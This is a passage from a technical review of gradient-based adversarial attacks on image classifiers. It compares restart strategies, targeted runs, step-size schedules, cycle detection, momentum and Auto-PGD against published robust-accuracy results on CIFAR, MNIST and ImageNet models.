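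Liu and colleagues compared PGD from random points with PGD from ODI points. Both attacks used four runs of 25 steps, the same margin loss and the same shrinking step size, but ODI took two extra steps to set up each run. Robust accuracy was 60.64% with random starts and 59.44% with ODI on the model trained with extra unlabeled images, and 56.43% and 55.32% on the model from Hendrycks and colleagues. ODI lowered robust accuracy by about one point on both models. Fifteen extra random starts had lowered it by only 0.2 points on the model trained with extra images, although that earlier test used longer runs and a different step size.

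### Learning where to start

ODI draws its weights without regard to the model. Liu and colleagues attacked 11 defended models with 50 ODI restarts per picture and recorded which weights succeeded. On some models, the successful weights tended to be negative for the true class and positive for the class that the model ended up choosing, as one would expect. On others, the successful starts tended to raise the true class's logit, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to gradient masking.

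Their Adaptive Auto Attack uses this bias. The first restart uses random weights, as in ODI. The attack then adds up the weights from all successful runs and keeps only the sign of the total for each class. In later restarts, it draws the true class's weight from a range tilted towards the recorded sign. It sets the weight of one randomly chosen other class to 0.8 or −0.8, according to that class's sign, and draws the remaining weights at random.

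With five runs of 30 steps, the learned starts gave lower robust accuracy than ODI on all 11 models. The difference was 0.10 to 0.18 points on seven models and 0.39 to 2.51 points on the other four. As a control, Liu and colleagues reversed the learned directions, which made the attack weaker than ODI on all 11 models, by up to 14.8 points. The starting direction therefore matters, but on most models the learned starts fool the network on only 10 to 20 more images in 10,000 than ODI does.

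Adaptive Auto Attack also addresses the waste in the invented example, where nearly all the runs went to unbreakable pictures. Liu and colleagues attacked five models for 2,000 iterations and found that the pictures that eventually broke already ranked in the top 60% by margin loss after 100 iterations, and in the top 5% or higher later in the attack. So the attack drops the pictures with the lowest loss before each restart. It drops none at first, then 10%, then 20%, and eventually 97%. The remaining pictures get longer runs, which grow from 25 steps to 50.

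The evaluator counts dropped pictures as survivors, so dropping a picture can make a model look more robust than it is, but never less. The model looks too robust when the attack drops a breakable picture whose loss is still low.

In practice the saved computation more than made up for this. Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. On the model from Hendrycks and colleagues, it used about 183 backward passes per test picture to reach a robust accuracy of 54.76%. Mosbach's 1,000 restarts averaged at least 52,900 per picture, because each picture that survived the attack required 100,000.

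### One run for each wrong class

Restarts can also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, and with a margin loss it pushes the picture towards whichever wrong class currently has the largest logit. Suppose that on a cat picture the dog logit starts close behind the cat logit but can never overtake it inside the ball, while the frog logit starts far behind but can. Untargeted runs may push towards "dog" from every random start and fail, whereas a run that targets "frog" succeeds.

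Croce and Hein tested two versions of Auto-PGD, both with 100 iterations per run. One used five random restarts and no target class. The other made nine runs, each targeting a different one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Nine runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only the most likely few on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models. Robust accuracy fell from 60.64% to 59.54% on the model trained with extra unlabeled data, and from 56.96% to 54.94% on the model from Hendrycks and colleagues. On three CIFAR-10 defences the gap was more than 11 points. The exception was a defence whose classifier output changes abruptly with the input, so its gradients are of little use to either version of the attack.

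The comparison gave the targeted version an advantage of 900 iterations per picture against 500. The extra runs alone probably don't explain gaps of one or two points, since 15 more random restarts gained so little on the model with extra data. But when Liu and colleagues compared the attacks with equal budgets, the advantage of targets nearly vanished. Each attack used the margin loss and had five runs of 100 steps, and the targeted version aimed at only three classes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 defences.

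| Starting points or targets | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 60.65 | 54.29 | 51.50 | 52.98 |
| Three target classes | 60.51 | 54.08 | 51.59 | 50.92 |
| ODI starts | 59.74 | 53.49 | 51.13 | 38.56 |
| Learned starts | 59.61 | 53.37 | 51.08 | 38.08 |
| Learned starts, hard pictures dropped | 59.51 | 53.23 | 51.04 | 36.72 |

Aiming at three classes changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less on the first three models, while ODI lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Three targets may be too few, since an image that can be misclassified only as the sixth most likely class would survive. Neither study compared nine targets with nine random restarts, so it is uncertain how much of Croce and Hein's gain comes from the targets themselves.

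Random restarts did well on MNIST. Despite a smaller budget, five untargeted runs beat nine targeted ones on six of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, tied on one and lost on two. Mądry and colleagues had also found restarts most useful on MNIST, where final losses varied more and a run's result depended more on its starting point.

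## How should the step size be chosen, and should it shrink?

The step size must be large enough for the attack to cross the ε-ball in the steps available, but small enough for it to settle near a maximum of the loss. A fixed step of ε/4 does both tolerably well on most models. Attacks that start with large steps and shrink them avoid this compromise, although published comparisons rarely isolate how much the shrinking itself adds.

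### Reaching the edge of the ball

N steps of size α move a pixel by at most Nα, so a run from the original picture can reach a face of the ball (a value exactly ε above or below the original) only if Nα ≥ ε. A random start may put the pixel at the opposite face from the one it needs to reach, and crossing the ball then requires Nα ≥ 2ε.

With ε = 8/255, steps of 2/255 can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range in four updates, and from one end of the range to the other in eight. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 move a pixel by at most 2/255, so an evaluator who used that setting from the original image would search a ball of radius 2/255 but report the result for 8/255.

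An attack with the bare minimum number of steps can't recover from a step in the wrong direction, because undoing it takes another step. The early rule of Kurakin and colleagues, ten steps of 1 level for ε = 8, has two steps to spare, so a pixel can recover from one wrong move. Mądry and colleagues used twenty steps of 2 levels. Their runs begin at a random point and may need eight steps to cross the ball, which leaves twelve to spare.

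Evaluators still break this condition by accident. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained small neural networks to recognise phishing sites and malicious network traffic. They rescaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1 and attacked at nine perturbation budgets up to 0.30. PGD with 10 steps of 0.01 was weaker than the single-step fast gradient sign method, which is odd because PGD repeats and refines that step.

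They then varied the step size. The table shows the results on the network-traffic data. Accuracy is averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two middle columns are calculated by simple arithmetic.

| Step size | Farthest move in 10 steps | Budgets within reach (of 9) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.761 |
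| 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.674 |

The fast gradient sign method scored 0.713. PGD beat it only at the two step sizes that can reach a face at every budget, and doubling the step beyond that point barely helped.

With ten steps of 0.01, the attack can move a feature by at most 0.10, which is a third of the budget at ε = 0.30. At a budget of 0.033, four steps are enough to reach the boundary, and the projection leaves the feature exactly on it. The attack therefore fell short at the large budgets but not at the small ones. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame the projection at small budgets. They say that ten steps overshoot a budget of 0.033 and the projection keeps clipping the input, so it never reaches the boundary, while at ε = 0.30 ten steps add up to the full budget.

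They advise setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, separately for each budget. This fixes the shortfall, but the steps then add up to exactly ε, so none can be wasted. They describe the effect as specific to standardised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

### Why large steps bounce

In ordinary gradient ascent, each move is proportional to the slope, so the moves shrink as the search nears a peak. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by the full α, however gentle its slope. A pixel value can therefore overshoot the peak and jump back on the next step, when its slope has the opposite sign.

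The toy picture from the first section does this with a step of 6. It moves from (100, 150) to (106, 156), then to (108, 150), (108, 156), (108, 150) and so on. The first pixel stays at its limit, and the second keeps jumping between 150 and 156, skipping the band from 153 to 155 where the classifier is wrong.

A simple model gives the loss missed because of bouncing. Suppose the loss falls by ½h(b − b*)² when a pixel value b moves away from its best value b*. With step size α, a bouncing pixel alternates between a point at distance u on one side of b* and a point at distance α − u on the other. If u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to α, the average shortfall at either point is hα²/6, so halving the step size cuts it to a quarter. Running more iterations doesn't help much, because with hundreds of bouncing pixels, some will be at their worse point whenever others are at their better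 one.

Doldo and colleagues recorded this behavior in real networks. In one run on the CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabeled images, the attack ended up alternating between two points, and the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. For vectors of +1s and −1s, a cosine of 0.7 means that 15% of the entries differ, so about 460 of the image's 3,072 values were reversing direction at every step. The gradient signs for the other 85% were the same at both points, so those values must have been stuck at their limits, with the projection cancelling each move.

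Doldo and colleagues saw such cycles only on the boundary of the ball. They suggest that this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its boundary. A more direct reason is that a pixel value whose slope keeps the same sign moves to a face of the ball and stays there, so a cycle in the interior would need all 3,072 slopes to keep changing sign.

### Stopping when a run repeats itself

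In plain PGD, the next point depends only on the current point, because the model, the loss and the step size stay the same. If the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps for as long as it runs. It has already checked every point on that loop without finding an adversarial example, so it will never find one.

The argument fails if anything that determines the next move changes between visits. A step schedule may make the step smaller on the second visit, and a defence that adds random noise gives a different gradient each time. With momentum, the next move also depends on the path the attack took to the point, so even with a fixed step, an evaluator would have to see two consecutive points repeat before drawing the same conclusion.

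Doldo and colleagues turned the argument into a stopping rule. The attack starts from the original picture and checks after every update whether the model makes a mistake. If the model is still correct, the attack compares the current perturbation with earlier ones and stops if it finds a match. Storing a thousand full perturbations per picture would take a lot of memory, so the code multiplies each one by a fixed random vector to get a single number and stores a hash of that number. Two different perturbations could in principle share a hash and end a run too early, but the measured robust accuracy was identical with and without the stopping rule on all 12 models tested.

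Both attacks in the table take up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 and stop at the first success. Iteration counts are totals for the whole test set, in millions.

| Model | Dataset | Robust accuracy (%) | Iterations, plain PGD | Iterations with detection | Saving (%) | Median length of a failed run with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15 | 29.11 | 2.68 | 90.8 | 82 |
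| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.27 | 29.40 | 2.65 | 91.0 | 79 |
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 42.70 | 21.41 | 2.16 | 89.9 | 88 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03 | 27.56 | 16.07 | 41.7 | 578 |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 67.52 | 33.78 | 2.76 | 91.8 | 72 |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93 | 4.53 | 4.45 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.93 | 3.90 | 0.17 | 95.6 | 37 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19 | 4.83 | 0.18 | 96.2 | 34 |
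| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 40.22 | 4.05 | 3.98 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| Wide ResNet with extra data | CIFAR-10 | 62.01 | 6.21 | 3.37 | 45.8 | 442 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 59.05 | 5.92 | 0.27 | 95.4 | 40 |
| ResNet-18 (R18_ddpm) | CIFAR-10 | 59.61 | 5.97 | 0.22 | 96.4 | 33 |

Detection saved about 90% of the iterations on four of the five ImageNet models and about 95% on four of the seven CIFAR models. On two CIFAR-100 models it saved under 2%, because most failed runs were still reaching new points at step 1,000. Doldo and colleagues don't explain the exception. Both models come from the same earlier paper, so their training may be responsible.

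Running time fell by nearly as much as the iteration count on most models. On the two exceptions, the bookkeeping made the attack 0.3% and 1.9% slower. The savings are also smaller at lower step limits, and at 100 steps they were between 20% and 60% on several models. Doldo and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could use the same shortcut, but training attacks usually run for far fewer than 100 steps. The training attack of Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps, while the median failed run took 33 steps to repeat even on the model that cycled fastest.

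Cycle detection lets the attack use less computation but doesn't make it stronger. The table also shows how little a long fixed-step run does. On R18_ddpm, a typical failed run of 1,000 steps spends more than 950 of them repeating a loop. The evaluator can use those steps by jumping to a new random start whenever a loop appears. With 500 steps in total, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five of the seven CIFAR models. On the other two, which rarely cycled, accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher than without the jumps.

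### Shrinking the step

Smaller steps late in the run stop the bouncing. The simplest schedule keeps the step size constant, then cuts it at iterations chosen in advance. Suppose the toy attack takes four steps of 6, reaching (108, 150), and then switches to steps of 3. Its next update reaches (108, 153), where the attack succeeds.

A schedule can also shrink the steps too fast. If α starts at ε/4 and halves after every update, the steps add up to less than ε/2 however long the attack runs, so a pixel that starts at its original value can never change by the full ε. The steps have to shrink slowly enough that their sum stays well above 2ε.

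The cosine schedule does this smoothly. Liu and colleagues use it in Adaptive Auto Attack, with

αₜ = ½ ε · (1 + cos(π · (t mod N) / N)),

where t counts the updates from zero, N is the length of one run, and "t mod N" resets the schedule at each restart. For ε = 8/255 and N = 25, the first step is 8 levels, the thirteenth is 4.3 and the last is 0.03. The steps add up to ½(N + 1)ε, or 13ε in this case, against 6.25ε for 25 fixed steps of ε/4. But the last eight steps together cover only 0.76ε, so a pixel that is at the wrong face by then can't even get back to the middle of the ball. The attack explores in the first two thirds of the run and refines in the last third.

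Liu and colleagues used this schedule for every attack they compared. That made the comparison of starting points fair, but we can't tell from their results what the schedule contributes. Auto-PGD has been tested more directly against fixed steps.

The cosine formula also requires choosing N in advance. If an evaluator stops a 25-step run halfway, the steps are still more than 4 levels long, and a longer run has to start again. With a step of α/√t, where t starts at 1, the evaluator can stop or continue at any point. If the first step is ε/4, the first hundred steps add up to 4.6ε and the hundredth is ε/40.

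Shrinking the step size helps the attack settle on a local maximum of the loss, but Doldo and colleagues point out that this maximum may only lower the model's confidence without changing the label. A step size schedule doesn't make up for a poorly chosen loss function or starting point.

### Momentum

Momentum carries part of the previous movement over into the next update. There are two common forms, and they treat a bouncing pixel differently.

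MI-FGSM, an attack from 2018, keeps a running sum of gradients. At each update it multiplies the old sum by a factor μ, adds the new gradient divided by the sum of its entries' absolute values, and steps by α in the direction of the sign of the total. The earlier gradients outweigh a single unusual one, so it doesn't reverse the attack's direction. But each step still has its full length. On the toy picture with α = 6 and μ = 0.5, the second pixel keeps jumping between 150 and 156, as it did without momentum.

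Croce and Hein instead average the movements themselves. Their update computes the ordinary PGD result z and then mixes it with the previous move:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

A pixel that keeps moving in one direction settles at moves of α, since 0.75α + 0.25α = α. A pixel that reverses every time settles at moves of 0.6α, since 0.75α − 0.25 × 0.6α = 0.6α. This form of momentum therefore slows the pixels that keep reversing by 40% and leaves the others alone. On the toy picture with α = 6, the second update goes to (108, 153) and the model outputs "dog". That result is lucky, because a pixel moving by 0.6α can still bounce back and forth. Momentum only reduces this bouncing, while a decaying step removes it.

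The best evidence for momentum when the attacker knows the model comes from *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025). It reports attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks at once, using ten steps of ε/10 with ε = 8/255. Repeated sign steps without momentum fooled the networks on 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% of images, and adding momentum (MI-FGSM) raised these rates to 97.5%, 95.7% and 93.1%. However, ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε, so they only just meet the reach condition, and a pixel that reverses direction once cannot reach the edge of its allowed range. Momentum prevents some of these reversals, but a larger step might have closed part of the gap without it.

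### A separate step for each pixel

Tao and colleagues start by noting that the sign of a gradient entry g equals g divided by √(g²), so PGD already divides each pixel's gradient by its own current magnitude. A pixel with a nearly flat slope therefore moves as far as one with a steep slope.

They replace the current slope with a record of past ones. In the version that follows AdaGrad, a standard method for training networks, the attack averages the squares of all the gradients that a pixel value has had so far and divides by the square root of that average. The update for pixel value i is

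xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = Π( xₜ,ᵢ + (α/√t) · gₜ,ᵢ / √vₜ,ᵢ ), with vₜ,ᵢ = (g₁,ᵢ² + … + gₜ,ᵢ²) / t.

If a pixel's slope is 0.4 at the first step and −0.1 at the second, perhaps because it overshot a peak, the average of the squares is 0.085 and its square root is 0.29. The pixel then moves back by 0.34 of the base step, whereas the sign function would move it back by the full base step. A pixel with a constant slope moves by the full base step. The scaling therefore restores the slowing near a peak that the sign function removed, and does so separately for each pixel, while the factor 1/√t shrinks all the steps together.

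Their main attack, AdaMI, applies the same idea to the running sum in MI-FGSM. In the test on three networks, per-pixel scaling without momentum raised the success rate by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points over plain sign steps, to 94.2%, 88.0% and 83.5%. AdaMI's success rate was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than MI-FGSM's.

Most of the paper is instead about making adversarial examples for one network that also fool others. Per-pixel scaling helped less there than momentum did. Examples made for a ResNet-34 fooled an Inception-v3 network 20.6% of the time with plain sign steps, 21.4% with per-pixel scaling, 36.8% with momentum (MI-FGSM) and 38.4% with AdaMI. All four methods already fooled the ResNet-34 itself at least 99.6% of the time, so that comparison can't show a benefit for measuring robust accuracy.

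Tao and colleagues also prove that AdaMI converges to the maximum loss if its steps shrink as 1/√t and its momentum fades. They assume that the loss has a single peak inside the ball, on the grounds that the ball is small. But in 2017 Mądry and colleagues ran attacks from 100,000 random starts, and their results suggest that the loss has many separate peaks, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem still shows that sign steps are a poor choice even on easy problems, where a sign method with a fixed step may fail to converge.

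### The ε/4 default

When evaluators use a fixed step, ε/4 is a common choice. For ε = 8/255 it gives steps of 2/255, the value that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Twenty such steps can move a pixel by up to 40/255 in total, more than enough to cross the allowed range, which is 16/255 wide.

There is decent evidence for a step size of ε/4. Croce and Hein compared plain PGD and PGD with momentum at steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Of these six combinations, momentum with ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues chose ε/4 for their 12 models because it gave relatively good results, though they say it is not the best value for all of them.

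The exact step size matters little on ordinary adversarially trained models once the attack runs for enough steps. In Carmon and colleagues' grid, the results for the three step sizes were within 0.3 points of each other after 60 steps. Smaller steps can weaken a short attack more than a long one, which may explain part of the 0.8-point gap between the two 20-step attacks on the TRADES model.

A step size of ε/4 is sometimes a poor choice. It is too small for a run of fewer than eight steps from a random start, which can't take every pixel across the ball. It can be too large for long runs, many of which go round in loops because the step never shrinks. Croce and Hein also found models on which 2ε worked best, mainly defences that mask their gradients. A step of 2ε moves every pixel with a nonzero slope to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the attack jumps between corners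 of the ball. This search is crude, but it may do better than carefully following local slopes when those slopes are misleading.

An evaluator who tests several budgets should keep the ratio of step size to ε fixed. Rajhans and Khawarev instead kept the step fixed, so a step of 0.01 was almost a third of their smallest budget but a thirtieth of their largest. An evaluator with spare computation can run the attack with steps of both ε/4 and ε/10, which gives a measured robust accuracy no higher than either step gives alone.

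## How does Auto-PGD set its own step size, and is it better?

Auto-PGD starts with a step wide enough to cross the epsilon-ball and halves it when too few iterations raise the loss. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. In its developers' 2020 tests, Auto-PGD beat fixed-step PGD on most models, but the typical gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point. A 2025 study found Auto-PGD far weaker than plain PGD on four of seven models, though other measurements contradict that result.

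### What a fixed step gets wrong

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to correct three weaknesses in how evaluators used PGD, including its fixed step size. With a fixed step, the attack may never settle on a peak, and its result depends heavily on the step size the evaluator picks.

PGD also doesn't adapt to its number of iterations. It makes the same moves with 20 iterations as with 1,000, although only the longer attack has time to explore the ball before it settles. Croce and Hein found that the loss flattened after a few iterations at every step size except extremely small ones, which gave no better final results. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

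The last weakness is that PGD doesn't adjust its step size based on its progress. If the loss has not risen for 500 iterations, the next step is still as large as the first.

### The algorithm

Auto-PGD gives each picture its own step size, starting at 2ε. Each update combines the ordinary PGD move, weighted 0.75, with the previous movement, weighted 0.25, as in the momentum formula of the previous section. Croce and Hein include momentum because the first steps are so large. The first update has no previous movement, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

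On the toy picture, where ε is 8, Auto-PGD's first step size is 16. The first update takes the picture to the corner (108, 158), the second to (108, 148) and the third to (108, 153), where the model outputs "dog". Plain PGD with a step size of 16 would keep jumping between 158 and 142 in the second pixel. Momentum lets Auto-PGD reach points between these two values even with the largest step size, though hitting an adversarial example is again luck.

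The attack reviews its step size at a few iterations called checkpoints. For a budget of N iterations, checkpoint j comes at iteration

wⱼ = ⌈pⱼ · N⌉, with p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

The first period lasts 22% of the budget. Each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, until the periods reach a minimum of 6%. At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

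- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the attack has found no new highest loss since then.

The first condition detects simple bouncing. If the attack alternates between two points, the loss rises on every other update, well short of 75%. The second condition detects loops that the first misses. For example, the attack might cycle through four points, with the loss rising on three of the moves and falling on the fourth. Exactly 75% of the updates raise the loss, so the first condition would never halve the step. But the highest loss stays the same, so the second condition does.

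After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns the image to the point with the highest loss so far. A smaller step searches a smaller neighbourhood, so the attack should search around the best point it has found. If the step size stays the same, the attack continues from its current point.

With N = 100 there are eight checkpoints. For each one, the table shows how many updates must raise the loss to meet the first condition, and the step size if every checkpoint so far has halved it. The last column assumes ε = 8/255.

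| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Rises needed | Step if always halved | In pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 | 0.06 |

The last halving comes so late that at most one update uses ε/128. The attack also can't reach the common default of ε/4 before iteration 57, so more than half of its iterations use steps that most evaluators would consider too large. Croce and Hein intend the large early steps for exploration, in which the attack searches for good regions of the ball, and the smaller later steps for exploitation. They cite the success of random restarts as evidence that covering the whole ball matters.

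The checks need almost no extra computation, because each update computes the loss anyway.

The positions of the eight checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations, N. The first comes at iteration 6 when N = 25 and at iteration 220 when N = 1,000, so a 1,000-iteration run stopped after 200 iterations has only taken steps of 2ε. This also affects how to read a curve of robust accuracy against the number of iterations, because a longer run of Auto-PGD doesn't simply continue a shorter one, as it would in plain PGD. The two runs follow different paths once the shorter one has halved its step, so the longer run can fail to break a picture that the shorter one breaks.

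Croce and Hein chose the constants 0.75, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06, and acknowledge that they could be tuned. They kept the same values for every model so that an evaluator has nothing to adjust. Evaluators still use these values. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm with them.

### The comparison with fixed steps in 2020

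Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD to PGD with momentum on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes (2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100). They ran Auto-PGD with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations and compared each run with the fixed-step runs at the same iteration.

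Auto-PGD reached the highest average loss at every budget and almost always the lowest robust accuracy. The loss of the fixed-step runs plateaued at a lower value, whatever their step size. With a larger budget, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, as expected if longer exploration helps.

The larger test compared Auto-PGD with the six fixed-step versions of PGD from the previous section (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist changes in the maximum norm. Each attack had five runs of 100 iterations with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss and the difference of logits ratio, a margin loss introduced in the same paper that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The table shows averages over all 43 models, and its fixed-step column is for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did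 best.

| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six versions | Average robust accuracy, fixed step (%) | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 37 | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 35 | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Counting wins is a demanding test because it compares Auto-PGD with whichever of the six versions was best on each model. An evaluator would need six times the computation to find that version.

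Auto-PGD's average gain is larger than its gain on most individual models. With cross-entropy, the median difference between the two attacks is only 0.25 points. The differences add up to about 36 points over the 43 models, and six models contribute 26 of them. On one of these six, robust accuracy was 4.5% under Auto-PGD and 13.3% under the other attack. On all six, the full AutoAttack ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 33 points more than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did. Much of the average gain therefore comes from models on which neither attack gave a good estimate of robust accuracy.

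The pattern is clearer in individual results. The next table gives robust accuracy (per cent) with cross-entropy loss, and the best of the six fixed-step versions for each model.

| Model | Dataset | Best fixed-step version | Its result | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet with extra data | CIFAR-10 | ε/4, momentum | 61.79 | 61.47 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | ε/4, momentum | 55.21 | 55.08 |
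| Model of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ε/4, momentum | 44.81 | 44.56 |
| Model of Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | ε/4, momentum | 90.29 | 89.40 |
| Fast adversarial training | MNIST | ε/4, momentum | 86.30 | 84.74 |
| Feature Scatter | CIFAR-10 | 2ε, no momentum | 57.31 | 62.03 |
| Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10 | 2ε, no momentum | 62.52 | 69.36 |

Auto-PGD gained 0.1 to 0.3 points on the three ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and 0.9 and 1.6 points on the two MNIST models. It lost by 5 to 7 points on the last two defences, where steps of 2ε did best. Auto-PGD also starts at 2ε, but it soon shrinks the step if the loss doesn't rise often enough. When gradients are misleading, smaller steps make it follow them more closely and do worse. Croce and Hein report that Auto-PGD loses mostly on defences of this kind.

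A more recent test on an unusual model shows no advantage for Auto-PGD. Habibi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose internal state starts at random, so each pass gives a slightly different answer. They tested it with AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which runs two Auto-PGD attacks with different losses, averaging 20 gradients per update. Robust accuracy was 76.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points across five trained networks. Plain PGD gave 76.10% with 100 steps, five restarts and five gradients per update.

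### The conflicting result from 2025

Doldo and colleagues argue that the 2020 comparison was unfair to PGD because many of the fixed-step runs would have wasted part of their 100 iterations cycling through the same points instead of restarting from a new random point.

They ran AutoAttack's own code for Auto-PGD, with cross-entropy and a total of 500 iterations over five starts, on seven of the CIFAR models listed in the previous section. They compared it with a single run of PGD that used a step of ε/4, cycle detection and at most 500 iterations. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, so a positive difference means Auto-PGD was the weaker attack.

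| Model | Dataset | Auto-PGD | PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 56.48 | 45.02 | +11.46 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09 | 59.05 | +11.04 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 51.01 | 40.30 | +10.71 |
| Wide ResNet with extra data | CIFAR-10 | 69.35 | 62.02 | +7.33 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41 | 48.19 | +0.22 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46 | 38.93 | −0.47 |
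| ResNet-18 (R18_ddpm) | CIFAR-10 | 58.38 | 59.61 | −1.23 |

Doldo and colleagues conclude that plain PGD is often the more powerful attack. Auto-PGD is 7 to 11 points worse on four of their seven models, but on the other three the attacks are within about a point of each other, as one would expect from the 2020 tests.

Both studies tested the Wide ResNet that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra data in 2019, and both report a clean accuracy of 89.69%. Croce and Hein measured 61.86% accuracy under plain PGD with a step of ε/4, close to the 62.02% that Doldo and colleagues measured. However, their Auto-PGD results differ by almost eight points. Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with five runs of 100 iterations, and Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35%.

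The known settings don't account for this difference. Both studies used cross-entropy and ε = 8/255. The budgets also match at 500 iterations per image, since Doldo and colleagues count 3,467,500 iterations on the 6,935 surviving images. The result doesn't depend much on restarts either, since Croce and Hein got 61.74% from a single run. The unfair baseline that Doldo and colleagues describe would explain a change in PGD's figure, but that figure hardly changed.

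The 69.35% looks even stranger next to the 2020 result for Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Square Attack left the same model with 66.63% accuracy. If 69.35% were typical of Auto-PGD, then Auto-PGD with 500 gradient computations per picture would be weaker than random search, even though ordinary gradients work well on this model.

Other groups' measurements on other models also support the 2020 figures. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Yamamura, Sato and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with the margin loss on two CIFAR-100 models that Croce and Hein had tested the same way. The success rates Yamamura's group reported correspond to robust accuracies of 30.50% and 20.01%, each within about 0.1 percentage points of the 2020 figure.

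Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) tested two CIFAR-100 models that appear to be Improving_edm and Improving_trades, since the clean accuracies match to within 0.02 points. A single 100-iteration run of Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio gave 40.78% and 37.82%. Doldo and colleagues got 56.48% and 51.01% with cross-entropy and five times the budget.

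The losses differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Cross-entropy could be a poor choice for these two models. However, Doldo and colleagues report only marginal differences between cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio with Auto-PGD. Either that observation doesn't hold for these two models, or their Auto-PGD runs behaved differently from the other group's.

The cause of the large gaps is unknown, and the models that show them have no obvious feature in common that would explain them. Three of them rarely or slowly fell into cycles under plain PGD, but the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12 cycled quickly and has one of the largest gaps. The CIFAR-100 version has the same architecture but no such gap. Rerunning Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the Carmon model, with both studies' code and settings, would settle the most direct conflict. Until then, the 2020 figure has more support,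 and the four large gaps are weak evidence against Auto-PGD.

The other three models are more informative. Compared with PGD that jumps to new starts, Auto-PGD was 0.6 points worse on WRN-70-16, 0.2 points better on the CIFAR-100 XCiT-L12 and 1.0 point better on R18_ddpm. Both studies are consistent with a small gain on most models, with exceptions.

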